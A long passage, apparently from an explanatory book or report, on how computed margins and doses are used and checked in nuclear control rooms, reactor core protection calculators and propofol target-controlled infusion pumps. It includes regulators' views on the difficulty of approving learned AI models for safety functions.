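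A review subcommittee at GPU Nuclear, which operated Three Mile Island after the accident, supported letting crews work to a displayed margin of 25 °F below boiling after a tube rupture, if the company could verify that figure. The subcommittee also warned that the instruments could overstate the margin by more than 25 °F. Once water in the reactor is boiling, its temperature and boiling point rise and fall together, so the displayed margin nearly stops changing. A display that reads 30 °F too high would stay near 30 and never reach zero. An operator waiting for zero would miss the boiling, so the warning sign is a reading that has stopped changing.

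### The same margin from a curve and from a computer

Engineers can account for instrument errors in advance on a graph. They plot the boiling temperature against pressure, then draw a second line below it that allows for the required margin and the worst likely errors. The operator plots the current pressure and temperature and checks whether the point falls below the second line.

Suppose a plant requires a true margin of at least 15 °C, its thermometer may read 3 °C too low, and its pressure gauge may read 0.3 MPa too high. At 10 MPa, the pressure error adds 2.2 °C to the allowance, so the limit line must sit 15 + 3 + 2.2 = 20.2 °C below the boiling curve, at 290.8 °C. At 1 MPa, it must sit 33 °C below. A person would struggle to calculate this changing allowance in an emergency, but the printed line already includes it. However, a reading of 290 °C at 10 MPa is within the limit by less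 than a degree, and few people can read a printed graph that closely.

A computer display can subtract the temperature from the boiling point continuously. It can calculate the boiling point with a fixed formula, such as the one published by the International Association for the Properties of Water and Steam, or IAPWS:

β²ϑ² + n₁β²ϑ + n₂β² + n₃βϑ² + n₄βϑ + n₅β + n₆ϑ² + n₇ϑ + n₈ = 0

Here β is the fourth root of the pressure in megapascals, and ϑ = T + n₉/(T − n₁₀), where T is the boiling temperature in kelvin. The ten values of n are constants. The equation is quadratic in both β and ϑ, so a program can solve it directly for either pressure or temperature, and the two solutions are consistent.

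IAPWS supplies three test values for checking a program that calculates the boiling temperature. At 10 MPa, for example, the program should return 584.149488 kelvin (311.0 °C). The tests would expose most mistakes in typing the constants, but they don't check what the program does outside the formula's range. Water has no boiling point above 22.064 MPa, so a program that still displayed a margin there would be wrong.

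The formula is far more accurate than a control room needs. IAPWS compared the formula's boiling temperatures with those from its separate equations for water and steam, and over the range that includes 10 MPa they differed by at most 0.0006 per cent. That is less than 0.004 degrees in this example, while the instrument errors come to several degrees. Replacing the table with a formula therefore barely improves the accuracy of the margin, but it means nobody has to look up a row, remember the 14.7 or subtract under stress.

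A plant still needs a way to find the margin when the computer fails. McDuffie (1983), a senior vice president at Carolina Power & Light, described to the NRC how the Shearon Harris plant handles this. A plant computer calculates the margin and displays it on the main control board. The computer isn't safety-grade, but it takes its signals from safety-grade sensors and can run on battery for 30 minutes. The backup is a printed steam table and safety-grade displays of pressure and core temperature.

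If the computer fails, the operators do the kind of arithmetic that NUREG-0899 advises plants to minimize. This is reasonable for one lookup and one subtraction, and the exam question suggests that operators must still be able to do it. It would be much less reasonable for a value that takes a page of calculation. The crew can also use the steam table to check the computer's answer, but a faulty sensor could make both results wrong. Shearon Harris relied on duplicate channels to detect such faults.

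### How numbers get into a procedure

Most US plants based their new procedures on generic guidelines, which groups of owners with similar reactors developed from accident analyses. Each plant adapted the guidelines to its own equipment. Northern States Power's *Emergency Operating Procedures Generation Package* (1983) describes how the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota based its first drafts on the Westinghouse guidelines of July 1982. The plant would revise its procedures when Westinghouse's guidelines changed.

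A number can go wrong at any of these stages. The accident analysis may use a poor assumption, an engineer may adapt a generic value to the wrong pump, or a writer may copy it incorrectly. The NRC decided to review the process rather than every finished procedure. In its 1985 guide, the NRC explains that a one-time review would give no assurance about later revisions. Each plant had to submit:

- technical guidelines for its own reactor
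- a guide for procedure writers
- a description of how it would verify and validate the procedures
- a description of how it would train operators to use them.

NRC reviewers were to look for important differences from the generic guidelines, including any setpoint (the value at which equipment starts or an operator has to act) that a plant had calculated by another method. But plants didn't have to submit the plant-specific setpoints that the guidelines called for, such as those for starting emergency cooling automatically, so reviewers could approve the package without seeing all the numbers that operators would rely on. Regional inspectors later audited the procedures for consistency with the package, but that check would not necessarily reveal a wrong number derived by the approved method.

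The plant is responsible for updating the numbers. One plant's *Procedure Writers Guide* (1988) directs staff to take account of new safety calculations, operating experience at their own and other plants, and changes to the generic guidelines. Updates to those guidelines can be slow. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the committee responsible for the boiling water reactor guidelines met every quarter and approved a new revision in January 2013, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The committee left some items for the next revision, which was to include guidance for reactors that are already shut down.

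Most of the delay in correcting a number in a procedure comes from working out what the number should be and getting everyone to agree. A computer could put the new number into every copy overnight, but it would spread a wrong number just as quickly.

### Graphs for severe accidents

If the fuel starts to overheat and melt, the crew moves from the emergency procedures to severe-accident guidance. Staff must then choose among actions that may all have serious drawbacks, often while relying on damaged instruments. Some of the numbers they need depend on the time since shutdown, so a single setpoint isn't enough. Precalculated graphs let them read these numbers without a long calculation.

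One such number is the flow of water needed to carry away the heat from the fuel. A common approximation for that heat is

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year, this gives about 32 megawatts after one hour and 14 after a day. Heating a kilogram of water from 20 °C and boiling it all away at atmospheric pressure absorbs about 2.6 megajoules. The reactor therefore needs about 12.4 kilograms of water per second after an hour and 5.5 after a day.

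Operators should not have to calculate fifth roots in a control room during a meltdown. An engineer can calculate the values beforehand for many different times, plot them as a curve, add a safety margin and have a colleague check the result. The operator then needs only the time since shutdown to read the value from the curve.

However, the graph is correct only if all the water reaches the fuel and boils. If half of it leaks out through a broken pipe, the staff have to pump in twice as much, and they can't learn this from the graph unless the engineer has written that assumption beside the curve. A live calculation could include the leak if the instruments could still measure it. That is doubtful in a severe accident, and a simple graph with its assumptions printed on it may well be more useful than a detailed model with half its inputs missing.

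### Procedures on a screen

Computerized procedures show the steps and the numbers together. One of the earliest in a nuclear control room was Compro, a Westinghouse system that the Beznau plant in Switzerland adopted for its emergency procedures. The Swiss regulator approved it for the main control room in 2000, after three years of use in the plant's training simulator.

Compro reads the plant's instruments and works out which step should come next. It also finds points on curves and picks the right rows from tables, so the operators don't have to. NS Energy reports that an operator can display the curve with the current value marked on it. That makes the calculation much easier to check than a number alone. At 10 MPa and 290 °C, for example, an operator could see that the point is just under the limit and that a small change in pressure would push it over.

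The software moves to the next step only when the operator tells it to. At Beznau, the shift supervisor works through the procedure on the screen while the other operators watch the plant on conventional instruments. Each procedure has fewer than ten "key steps" that the supervisor must confirm on the conventional instruments. The plant chose steps that these instruments can verify and that are either critical or decide whether the crew moves to another procedure.

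An engineer normally arrives within 15 minutes of the shutdown and makes another check. The engineer uses mainly conventional instruments to decide independently which procedure the crew should be following, then compares the answer with the supervisor's. If the computer's result doesn't match, the crew switches Compro off and continues on paper.

This is a better check than having two pilots type the same spoken weight into two tablets, because the engineer starts from the plant's condition instead of the supervisor's answer. But the engineer checks only the key steps, so a wrong value from a curve could go unnoticed in another step. The checks also take time, although Beznau's crews usually finish the first procedure in five minutes and are supposed to take no more than ten.

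NS Energy reports that the system saves operators time and makes them more accurate, but gives no error counts or response times to compare with paper procedures. Time savings on lookups are plausible. It is less clear whether crews make fewer mistakes overall, because a computer can fail in ways that paper can't, such as losing a sensor signal or showing an old value as if it were current.

The NRC reviews these systems under the computer-based procedures section of its human factors guidelines, NUREG-0700. Operators should be able to check the system's assessment of the plant, override its calculations, and fall back on paper procedures. The research behind this guidance didn't find enough evidence to write guidelines for every feature. *Review of the IEEE Standard for Computerized Operating Procedure Systems* also found gaps in the NRC's guidance and suggested that a standard the Institute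 of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was then drafting might help fill them. IEEE published the result in 2011 as a guide, IEEE 1786.

The paper backup has to match the software. If engineers correct a curve in the software but not in the paper copy, a crew that loses the computer during an emergency will switch to the old values.

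## Core protection calculators: reactor shutdown from a computed margin

A control room crew has minutes to work through an emergency procedure, but some faults require a reactor to shut down within seconds, so an automatic protection system decides when to shut it down. In its simplest form, the system compares single measurements, such as power or pressure, with preset limits. If a measurement passes its limit, the system drops the control rods into the core, which engineers call a trip.

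Combustion Engineering, an American reactor supplier, used computers called core protection calculators at Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 (ANO-2), which the NRC licensed in the late 1970s. They estimate how close the hottest part of the fuel is to damage and shut down the reactor if the margin becomes too small, without anyone checking the result first. The company also used them in its later reactors at San Onofre, Waterford and Palo Verde.

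### Two margins that no instrument can read

Reactor fuel sits in long, thin metal rods with water flowing past them. Small steam bubbles that form on a rod and break away carry heat off very well. If the rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, the cooling suddenly gets much worse, and the metal can overheat and fail. This is the departure from nucleate boiling, and the calculators measure the distance to it as a ratio:

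DNBR = heat flux at which cooling would fail ÷ actual heat flux

Heat flux is the heat passing through each unit of the rod's surface area. A ratio of 2 means the spot could give off twice as much heat before the film formed.

Operators can't observe this point in a running reactor. According to the 1982 technical specifications for the Fort Calhoun reactor in Nebraska, engineers relate it to power, flow, temperature and pressure through an equation called the CE-1 correlation. Like a learned model, the equation is fitted to data, in this case laboratory measurements. But people chose its form, and a reviewer can read it and compare it with the test results.

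The other computed quantity is the local power density, the heat produced per foot of rod at the hottest spot. If it rises too far, the fuel in the middle of the rod can melt. The NRC training manual *Core Operating Limit Supervisory System (COLSS)* (2008) gives the limits as a boiling ratio of 1.2 and a power density of 21 kilowatts per foot. The ratio limit is above 1 to allow for scatter in the measurements behind the equation. In one plant's table of trip settings, the reactor trips slightly earlier, at a ratio of 1.24 and a power density of 20.3 kilowatts per foot.

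### From the sensors to the trip

There are four calculators, each in its own channel with its own sensors. A diagram in the NRC's *Core Protection Calculators*, a set of training slides, shows the main steps:

1. The program calculates the coolant flow from the speeds of the four pumps.
2. It estimates the reactor's power in two ways, from the temperature rise of the water and from neutron detectors outside the reactor vessel, and uses the higher answer.
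3. It works out how the power varies from top to bottom, using three detector signals. It corrects them for control rods and water temperature, which affect how many neutrons reach the detectors.
4. It looks up in a table how unevenly the power is spread across the core for the current rod positions. Two separate computers check for rods that are out of line with their group and supply a penalty factor, which makes the result more pessimistic.
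5. It calculates the local power density and the boiling ratio, then compares them with the trip limits.

Even this live computation relies on a lookup table. Calculating how power is distributed across the core from basic physics would take too long, so engineers do it beforehand for different rod positions.

The full boiling calculation is also too slow to repeat for every small change. Between full calculations, the program updates the last answer, R₀, using the rate at which the ratio changes with each input:

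R ≈ R₀ + Σ (∂R/∂xᵢ) Δxᵢ

Suppose R₀ is 1.86 and the ratio falls by 0.02 for every 1 per cent loss of flow. If the flow drops by 5 per cent, the quick estimate, a straight-line extrapolation, is 1.76. The next full calculation replaces it. If the pumps are slowing down, the program also projects the ratio a short way ahead and uses the lower of the two values.

A simplified example shows what the main calculation can detect. Suppose the average rod produces 5.4 kilowatts per foot. The hottest rod produces 1.5 times the average, its hottest point is 1.3 times its own average, and one side of the core is running 2 per cent high. The local power density is

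5.4 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.02 = 10.7 kilowatts per foot

which is well below 20.3. If the rod has a circumference of 0.1 feet, the heat flux is 107 kilowatts per square foot. If cooling would fail at 200, the boiling ratio is 200/107.4 = 1.86.

Suppose a pump stops and the reduced flow lowers the failure point from 200 to 130 before the power changes. The ratio falls to 1.21 and the channel sends a trip signal. A limit on power alone would not detect this, although a separate limit on flow could.

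The reactor trips when at least two of the four channels send a trip signal. If the channels calculate 1.22, 1.23, 1.26 and 1.60, the reactor shuts down even though the last channel greatly overestimates the margin. If a broken sensor makes one channel show 1.10 while the others stay near 1.86, the reactor keeps running.

The calculation is designed for a defined range of operating conditions. The NRC slides list ranges of 465.1 to 605 °F for the temperature of the water entering the core and 1,750 to 2,400 pounds per square inch for its pressure, along with limits on how uneven the power can be. *CPC Functional Design Requirements*, the specification for the software, includes separate "auxiliary trips" that shut the reactor down when conditions leave the range the engineers analysed, so the program doesn't have to extrapolate.

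### Fixed limits and fixed coefficients

A preset limit on one measurement is much easier to check, but it has to allow for the worst case of everything else. Suppose a reactor could safely reach 130 per cent of full power in ideal conditions. Low pressure would reduce that by 8 points, hot water by 10 and a very uneven spread of power by 12. A preset power limit has to allow for all three at once, so it must be set at 100 per cent, which leaves no room above normal operation.

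If pressure and temperature are normal and uneven power lowers the limit by only 4 points, a live calculation can set the limit at 126. Engineers still have to subtract a margin for errors in the sensors and the method. If that margin is 10 points, the limit becomes 116, which is 16 points above the fixed limit.

Westinghouse reactors use a simpler compromise. They measure the temperature rise across the core and compare it with a limit that moves with conditions:

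ΔT limit = ΔT₀ × [K₁ − K₂(T − T′) + K₃(P − P′) − f]

Here ΔT₀ is the temperature rise at full power, T is the average water temperature and P is the pressure. T′ and P′ are their normal values, the Ks are fixed coefficients, and f allows for uneven power between the top and bottom of the core. The design also compensates for signal delays, according to a review of the Westinghouse trips, but this version leaves out that compensation.

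With illustrative coefficients of 1.2, 0.015 per °F and 0.0007 per pound per square inch, the limit is normally 120 per cent of the full-power temperature rise. If the water is 5 °F above normal and the pressure is 100 pounds per square inch below normal, the limit falls to 1.2 − 0.075 − 0.07 = 1.055, or 105.5 per cent. A reviewer can check this calculation by hand. But the equation has no term for individual control rod positions, so engineers must choose coefficients that are safe for the worst rod arrangement they allow.

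### How much the calculation gained

The later reactors operated at higher power densities. According to the NRC's *Plant Differences* (2008), Combustion Engineering's older cores operated at about 75 to 83 kilowatts per litre, ANO-2 at 96.6, and the later plants at about 95. The NRC's COLSS manual says the protection calculators and a separate monitoring program together allowed much higher power densities than earlier protection systems.

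The calculators probably don't explain all of the difference in power density. The older plants mostly had fuel assemblies with a 14 by 14 grid, while ANO-2 and later plants had a 16 by 16 grid in an assembly of about the same width. The larger grid has about 30 per cent more positions, so each rod can produce less heat for the same total power. Because the calculators and the larger grid arrived together, comparing power densities alone can't show how much each contributed.

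The protection calculators are less accurate than the monitoring program, COLSS, because they have to be fast and reliable, so they are designed to err on the safe side. COLSS runs on the ordinary plant computer and can use slower, more accurate calculations and less reliable instruments because it only raises alarms and never trips the reactor. If COLSS is out of service, operators have to follow the most restrictive protection calculator, and the NRC expects that they will probably have to reduce power.

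COLSS helps with safety too, although the plant doesn't depend on it for protection. During a fast loss of cooling, the calculators can shut the reactor down in time only if it starts with enough margin. Operators must maintain that margin during normal operation, and COLSS shows them how much they have.

Digital limits also have the advantage that, according to ANO-2's technical specifications, they don't drift as analog equipment commonly does. In the table of trip settings, the high water level trip for the steam generator has a setting of 93.7 per cent and an allowable value of 94.589 per cent, while the boiling ratio trip has 1.24 for both. The sensors can still be wrong, so the calculation includes an allowance for measurement errors.

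### A number that operators have to type in

Each calculator uses one of four sets of neutron detectors around the reactor, so it can't tell whether one side of the core is producing more power than another. The operator has to enter this imbalance, called azimuthal tilt, as an "addressable constant", a number that staff can change without changing the program.

The calculators initially assume a tilt of 2 per cent. COLSS calculates the real tilt from detectors inside the core and raises an alarm if it exceeds the assumed value. But COLSS and the calculators don't communicate, because only the calculators are safety equipment. When the tilt increases, an operator has to enter the new value in the calculators and then in COLSS as the alarm setting.

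If someone enters 10 per cent in COLSS but leaves 2 per cent in the calculators, a real tilt of 9 per cent won't set off that alarm. In the earlier example, the calculated power density would be 10.7 kilowatts per foot instead of 11.5. This is the same kind of gap as at Melbourne, where only a person linked the tablet to the flight computer. But the error here is much smaller, and the plant must reduce power if the tilt reaches 10 per cent.

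A programming error is harder to contain because all four calculators run the same program. They can all make the same mistake, and voting doesn't help. The plant's other trips provide some protection. The table with the computed limits also includes ordinary trips for steam generator level and pressurizer pressure, which don't depend on the boiling calculation.

### How the NRC reviewed the software

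The NRC reviewed the program, its test results and the data it used. The chapter on the calculations in the program's specification, *CPC Functional Design Requirements*, runs to more than 160 pages. A person could read every step, but checking the whole method would take far longer than checking a trip equation.

Combustion Engineering tested the software in two phases. Phase I, run on a single-channel facility in Windsor, Connecticut, checked whether programmers had implemented the requirements correctly. Phase II tested the complete system and compared its steady and changing outputs with the design analysis's predictions. These are mainly verification tests. They can find a missing instruction, but they will miss an error in the boiling equation if the predictions use the same equation.

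At Palo Verde Unit 1, for example, the software included about forty numbered change requests. Arizona Public Service Company's *PVNGS Unit 1 CPC/CEAC Software* (1984) records that in December 1984 the plant's owner sent the NRC test reports and a list of the stored constants. The supplier, Combustion Engineering, answered the NRC's further questions in February 1985 in *Response to NRC Questions on PVNGS-1 Rev. 01 CPC Software*.

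The NRC also examined the physics behind the computed margin. For ANO-2's second load of fuel, the owner replaced the program for analysing thermal margin and the equation for predicting boiling failure. The NRC's review of the reload covered reports on both changes and on the effect of bent fuel rods, which can narrow the channels that water flows through. The supplier, Combustion Engineering, was still answering questions about the reload in July 1981, according to its *Response to Questions on Documents Supporting the ANO-2 Cycle 2 License Submittal*.

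Later changes went through different controls, depending on what was changing:

- A new trip limit needed a change to the plant's licence. Campbell (1985), in *Proposed Technical Specifications Change Request*, asked the NRC to revise ANO-2's boiling limit after a new study of bent rods.
- The NRC could also review the constants stored with the program. One NRC safety evaluation accepted smaller penalty factors after a change in December 1984, but the agency planned to examine the reduction again in a generic review.
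- Plants controlled addressable constants through their own procedures. San Onofre sent its procedure to the NRC after a telephone request in August 1983.

The controls also apply to replacement equipment. Entergy's *License Amendment Request to Implement a Digital Upgrade*, submitted in July 2020, seeks approval to replace the calculators at Waterford. The design in Westinghouse's *Common Qualified Platform Core Protection Calculator System* keeps a list of failed sensors and a snapshot of the data at the time of a trip, so engineers can investigate what happened.

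### Errors after installation

In August 1982, the reactor's supplier told the operator of San Onofre Unit 2 that the installed software didn't match its specification. The NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1982) explains that the program didn't apply the proper penalty factors to local power density when the computers checking the rod positions had failed. The calculated power density could therefore have been too low.

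The reactor was at zero power when the report was filed. The operator saw no safety concern because the error affected only low-power operation with the rod computers in a very unlikely configuration. It took no immediate action but planned to restore the larger factor in the software. Qualification testing had found the discrepancy, which is good evidence that testing against a specification works. It also suggests that the earlier checks had missed something, even though people had written every line of the program.

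Strange outputs can also come from the inputs. *Licensee Event Report 94-005-01* (Levine, 1994) describes fluctuations in the power that the calculators at Palo Verde Unit 1 computed from water temperatures. The slides show two inlet and two outlet temperatures feeding that calculation, so an unsteady result doesn't by itself mean that the code is faulty.

### What regulators say about learned models

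In 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which explains why a learned model would have difficulty replacing the protection calculators. The paper isn't a set of requirements or formal guidance, and approval by one regulator wouldn't bind the others.

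The paper groups AI systems by how much harm a failure could cause and how independently they act. The most demanding group includes systems, such as AI-optimised protection algorithms, whose failure could significantly affect safety and whose output people may not be able to check in time. Existing core protection calculators also act before anyone can check the answer, but engineers can inspect and test the method beforehand.

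CNSC, ONR and NRC see several obstacles to doing the same with AI. Most such systems are hard to trace from input to output, and testing alone can't provide significant assurance for systems this complex. The regulators also say no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. For some uses, failure may be so serious that AI would be "very challenging to justify".

It is hard to put a failure probability on conventional software too, so that difficulty is not a decisive argument against learned models. Nobody could have calculated the chance of the San Onofre error before finding it. The stronger argument is that engineers could trace that error to particular penalty factors and correct them, whereas with a learned model they might find a wrong output but no comparable mistake to fix. Retraining the model could also change other outputs.

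Retraining would also be hard to fit into the existing change controls. The regulators warn that if a model keeps adapting to new data, earlier evidence of its performance can quickly become obsolete. A plant could freeze the model between approvals, much as it controls the calculators' constants. That would keep the software stable but wouldn't show that the model was correct.

The three regulators say that new techniques may eventually verify AI well enough for high-consequence uses, although nuclear standards written for AI are unlikely in the near future. They also proposed more joint work in a 2024 briefing to the World Institute for Nuclear Security. The NRC held a workshop in September 2024 on how its existing rules apply to AI, partly to prepare for future safety reviews, according to its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. The NRC planned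 its sixth workshop to continue that discussion, with updates on its strategy and presentations from industry.

For now, the joint paper recommends the simplest suitable technology and suggests limiting what an AI component can do with conventional systems. For example, a learned model could recommend rod movements that spread the power more evenly, while the existing calculators kept control of reactor trips. A bad recommendation might still cause an unnecessary shutdown, which the regulators also count as a safety problem because every trip puts demands on the systems that protect the reactor.

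## Infusion and insulin pumps that calculate the dose

Anaesthetists most often use propofol to make patients unconscious for an operation. Too little can let the patient wake up, and too much can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The effect depends on how much of the drug has reached the brain, which nobody can measure directly. A laboratory can measure the concentration in a blood sample, but not quickly enough to guide the dose.

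In target-controlled infusion, the anaesthetist enters the patient's weight, and for some models age, height and sex, then chooses a target concentration. The pump calculates how fast to inject the drug and keeps adjusting the rate. Like the reactor protection calculators, the pump works from a quantity that no instrument can read. But the anaesthetist stays with the patient, watches blood pressure and other signs, and can change the target at any time.

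### The Marsh model step by step

The pump uses a pharmacokinetic model, a set of equations for how the body distributes and removes a drug. *Pharmacokinetic models for propofol* (Absalom, Mani and colleagues, 2009) describes the Marsh and Schnider models, the two that most pumps then offered, each named after its first author.

The Marsh model treats the body as three compartments. The drug enters a central compartment, which includes the blood. Some of it moves into a second compartment that fills quickly, some moves into a third that fills slowly, and the body breaks some down. The central compartment holds 0.228 litres per kilogram of body weight, or about 16 litres in a person who weighs 70 kilograms. Five constants set the speed of each movement:

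| Constant | Movement | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|
| k₁₀ | Out of the body from the central compartment | 0.119 |
| k₁₂ | Central to fast | 0.112 |
| k₂₁ | Fast back to central | 0.055 |
| k₁₃ | Central to slow | 0.042 |
| k₃₁ | Slow back to central | 0.0033 |

A value of 0.119 means that the drug leaves at a rate of 11.9 per cent of the current amount per minute.

Suppose the target is 3 micrograms per millilitre, which is the same as 3 milligrams per litre. The first dose has to fill the central compartment to that level:

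3 × 0.228 × 70 = 47.9 milligrams

On the pump described in *High initial target blood concentration in target‐controlled infusion*, the calculated blood concentration reaches the target in about 15 seconds, but the calculated brain concentration takes about 15 minutes to reach it.

The pump then has to replace whatever leaves the central compartment. At first the other two compartments are empty and nothing flows back, so the loss is 0.119 + 0.112 + 0.042 = 27.3 per cent per minute. That comes to 13.1 milligrams per minute, or 11.2 milligrams per kilogram per hour. As the other compartments fill, more of the drug returns and the pump can slow down. With the blood concentration constant, the rate after t minutes is

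target × V₁ × [k₁₀ + k₁₂e^(−k₂₁t) + k₁₃e^(−k₃₁t)]

where V₁ is the central volume. The two exponential terms shrink with time. In a very long infusion only the first term would remain, which gives 4.9 milligrams per kilogram per hour.

A reviewer can check this fixed formula with a calculator, and it is short enough that researchers have asked language models to write code for it.

### A schedule that fits on a card

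Before these pumps, anaesthetists set the infusion rate by hand. In a schedule that Roberts and colleagues published in 1988, in *Induction and maintenance of propofol anaesthesia*, the patient receives a single initial dose of 1 milligram per kilogram. The infusion then runs at 10 milligrams per kilogram per hour for ten minutes, 8 for the next ten and 6 after that. The schedule is in effect a three-row lookup table for a single target, a blood propofol concentration of 3 micrograms per millilitre.

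The Marsh equations can also predict the concentration that the manual schedule would produce:

| Time | Pump's rate (mg/kg/h) | Manual rate (mg/kg/h) | Concentration predicted for the manual schedule (µg/ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the first dose | 11.2 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 10 minutes | 9.2 | 10, changing to 8 | 3.2 |
| 20 minutes | 8.0 | 8, changing to 6 | 3.0 |
| 30 minutes | 7.3 | 6 | 2.6 |
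| 60 minutes | 6.5 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 120 minutes | 6.1 | 6 | 2.9 |

After the first few minutes, dosing from the card stays within about 0.4 of the target. Over the first hour, a 70-kilogram patient receives 560 milligrams with the card and 593 with the pump. For one steady target in a typical adult, calculating the dose live has very little benefit.

Live calculation helps more when the target changes. Suppose the anaesthetist raises the target from 3 to 4 after an hour because the surgeon is about to do something more painful. The pump gives another 16 milligrams, raises the rate from 6.5 to 10.2, and then lowers it again. Raising the manual rate by a third would give only 8, with no extra dose. A card could include a row for this change, but the right rate depends on every earlier change and when it happened, so a complete set of cards would be impossibly large.

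A card also has to suit the patient. Children need higher propofol rates than adults, and *The use of propofol infusions in paediatric anaesthesia* (McFarlan, 1999) gives a separate manual schedule for ages 3 to 11, derived from published models. It starts at 15 milligrams per kilogram per hour, compared with 10 for adults.

### Checking the arithmetic

A laboratory can test a pump's arithmetic without a patient. Kenny and White, in *A portable target controlled propofol infusion system*, connected a hand-held computer to a syringe pump and set targets of 1, 3 and 5 micrograms per millilitre. Each minute, they compared the total volume delivered with the volume the model required. This tests the mechanics as well as the program, which matters because the motor can push the syringe too far even when the calculation is correct.

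The first commercial system, the Diprifusor, also checked itself during the operation. One processor calculated the rate and ran the pump. A second, simpler processor monitored the motor to calculate how much drug the pump had delivered, and estimated the concentration from that amount. If the two processors' estimates differed significantly, the pump shut down. Later "open" pumps, which accept different models and ordinary syringes, had a single processor when Absalom and colleagues reviewed them.

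The second processor could detect a programming fault or a slipping motor, but not a poor model, because both processors estimated the concentration from the same model of a patient.

### Exact arithmetic and the wrong concentration

Researchers test the model by taking blood samples and calculating

error = (measured − predicted) / predicted

*¿Qué aprendimos de los modelos de propofol?* (Sepúlveda, 2011) gives figures for nine patients in whom the Marsh model's typical error was 24.6 per cent in either direction. At a target of 3, the real concentration would be about 2.3 or 3.7. The Schnider model's error was almost the same, at 23.6 per cent. Improving the pump's arithmetic could not remove an error of this size.

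A model's errors are larger in patients unlike the patients it was built from. Sepúlveda's group studied people aged 69 to 100 and found errors of about 60 per cent with the Marsh model. The Schnider model, which many had recommended for older patients, underestimated their concentrations by more than 40 per cent, so they were more deeply anaesthetized than the display indicated. In *Pharmacokinetic model driven infusion of propofol in children*, Marsh, White and colleagues (1991) ran an adult model on 20 children and found that it consistently predicted higher concentrations than the blood samples showed. They then derived new constants and tested them on ten more children.

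The adult constants rest on thin evidence. They come from an earlier study of 18 patients, and Absalom and colleagues could find no published reason for the later increase in the central volume. The data behind the Diprifusor's constant for the delay between blood and brain never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A programmer can pass verification by reproducing these numbers exactly, but that does not validate the numbers themselves.

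Two pumps with the same target can therefore give very different doses. Newer pumps can aim at the brain concentration, often called the effect site, by briefly pushing the blood concentration above the target. For a 40-year-old man who weighs 70 kilograms, is 170 centimetres tall and has a target of 4 micrograms per millilitre, the first doses are:

| Model | Aiming at the blood | Aiming at the brain |
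|---|---|---|
| Marsh, original delay constant | 64 mg | 172 mg |
| Marsh, faster delay constant | 64 mg | 98 mg |
| Schnider | 17 mg | 77 mg |

The blood figures are the target multiplied by the central volume, which the Schnider model fixes at 4.27 litres for everyone. The brain figures come from Absalom and colleagues, who advise anaesthetists to use the models they know best and say that most experts would avoid the settings behind the 17 and 172 milligram doses. An anaesthetist used to one model can't safely use the same target with another.

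The Schnider model has a second problem, which comes from extrapolation. It uses a formula for a man's lean body mass, in kilograms and centimetres:

1.1 × weight − 128 × (weight / height)²

For a man 180 centimetres tall, the lean-mass formula wrongly gives a lower figure as his weight rises, from 76.6 kilograms of lean mass at a weight of 140 kilograms to 62.0 at 200. The model then roughly doubles his estimated rate of drug removal, from 0.86 to 1.73 per minute, and the pump would overdose him to compensate. Both weights are above the range of the 24 volunteers behind the model, who weighed between 44 and 123 kilograms.

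Manufacturers handled this in two ways. One pump holds the calculated lean mass at its maximum for the patient's height. Another doesn't accept weights above the point where lean mass reaches that maximum. This limit keeps the pump within the range where the formula makes sense, but for a heavier patient the anaesthetist has to enter a false weight or use another method.

More data have improved the models, but not for every patient. Absalom and Schnider (2025), in *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models*, report that the newer Eleveld model predicts reasonably well in children, healthy adults and obese adults but less well in elderly patients. *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol*, a systematic review, also finds that no model is best for all patients. The target a patient needs can also change during an operation. Tremelot and colleagues had to lower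 the propofol target from about 3.0 to 2.0 during the stage of a liver transplant when the patient has no liver, according to *Bispectral Index Guidance Reduced Target Plasma Propofol Concentration During ERCP in Patients*.

### Trials against manual infusion

*Target-controlled infusion versus manually-controlled infusion of propofol for general anaesthesia or sedation* (Leslie, Clavisi and Hargrove, 2008) reviewed 20 randomized trials with 1,759 patients. Anaesthetists adjusted the pump less often with target-controlled infusion, in which the pump calculates the infusion rate, but patients received somewhat more propofol. The review found no clinically important difference in the quality of anaesthesia or in adverse events. The trials were of poor quality, and the reviewers made no firm recommendation for either method.

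The preprint *Total Intravenous Anaesthesia with Propofol* reported much the same results from a later trial of 52 patients. Computed infusion took 95 seconds to bring on unconsciousness, compared with 80 by hand, and used a smaller first dose (118 milligrams compared with 133). Recovery times, blood pressure and adverse events were similar with both methods.

These results are unsurprising because the card closely follows the pump at a steady target. In both groups, an anaesthetist was watching the patient and correcting the dose, which would hide many of the model's errors. The trials are better evidence that computed infusion is safe and convenient under supervision than that its predictions are accurate.

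Some experimental systems make the corrections themselves, using a monitor that turns electrical activity in the brain into a score. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, automatic control of three drugs kept anaesthesia adequate 87 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for anaesthesiologists. But the definition of "adequate" included keeping the brain score within a set range, which such controllers do well.

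### Approval outside the United States

The Diprifusor was fairly easy for a regulator to assess because it held one model for one drug and accepted only the manufacturer's prefilled syringes. Glen (1998) explains in *The development of 'Diprifusor'* that the developers chose the model's constants by simulating a known infusion scheme with several published models. According to Sepúlveda, two studies totaling 67 patients evaluated the chosen model, and a later study of more than 400 patients was the basis for the recommended targets.

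Regulators first approved target-controlled infusion pumps in 1996. In *Target-Controlled Infusion*, Absalom, Glen and colleagues (2016) report that the pumps were approved or available in at least 96 countries, and estimate that about 25,000 first-generation pumps were sold. Manufacturers sold more than 36,000 second-generation pumps between 2004 and 2013.

The United States was the exception. *Variability of Target controlled Infusion Is Less* calls the reasons obscure but suggests that concerns about accuracy probably delayed approval. It counters persuasively that, for a drug that follows models of this type, no infusion method can produce a wider spread of concentrations than a single injection does, because the spread comes from differences between patients. An anaesthetist who sets the rate by hand faces the same uncertainty but has no estimated concentration on a screen. Trusting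 that estimate too much can still do harm, but that is a reason for training and clear labelling more than for keeping the pump off the market.
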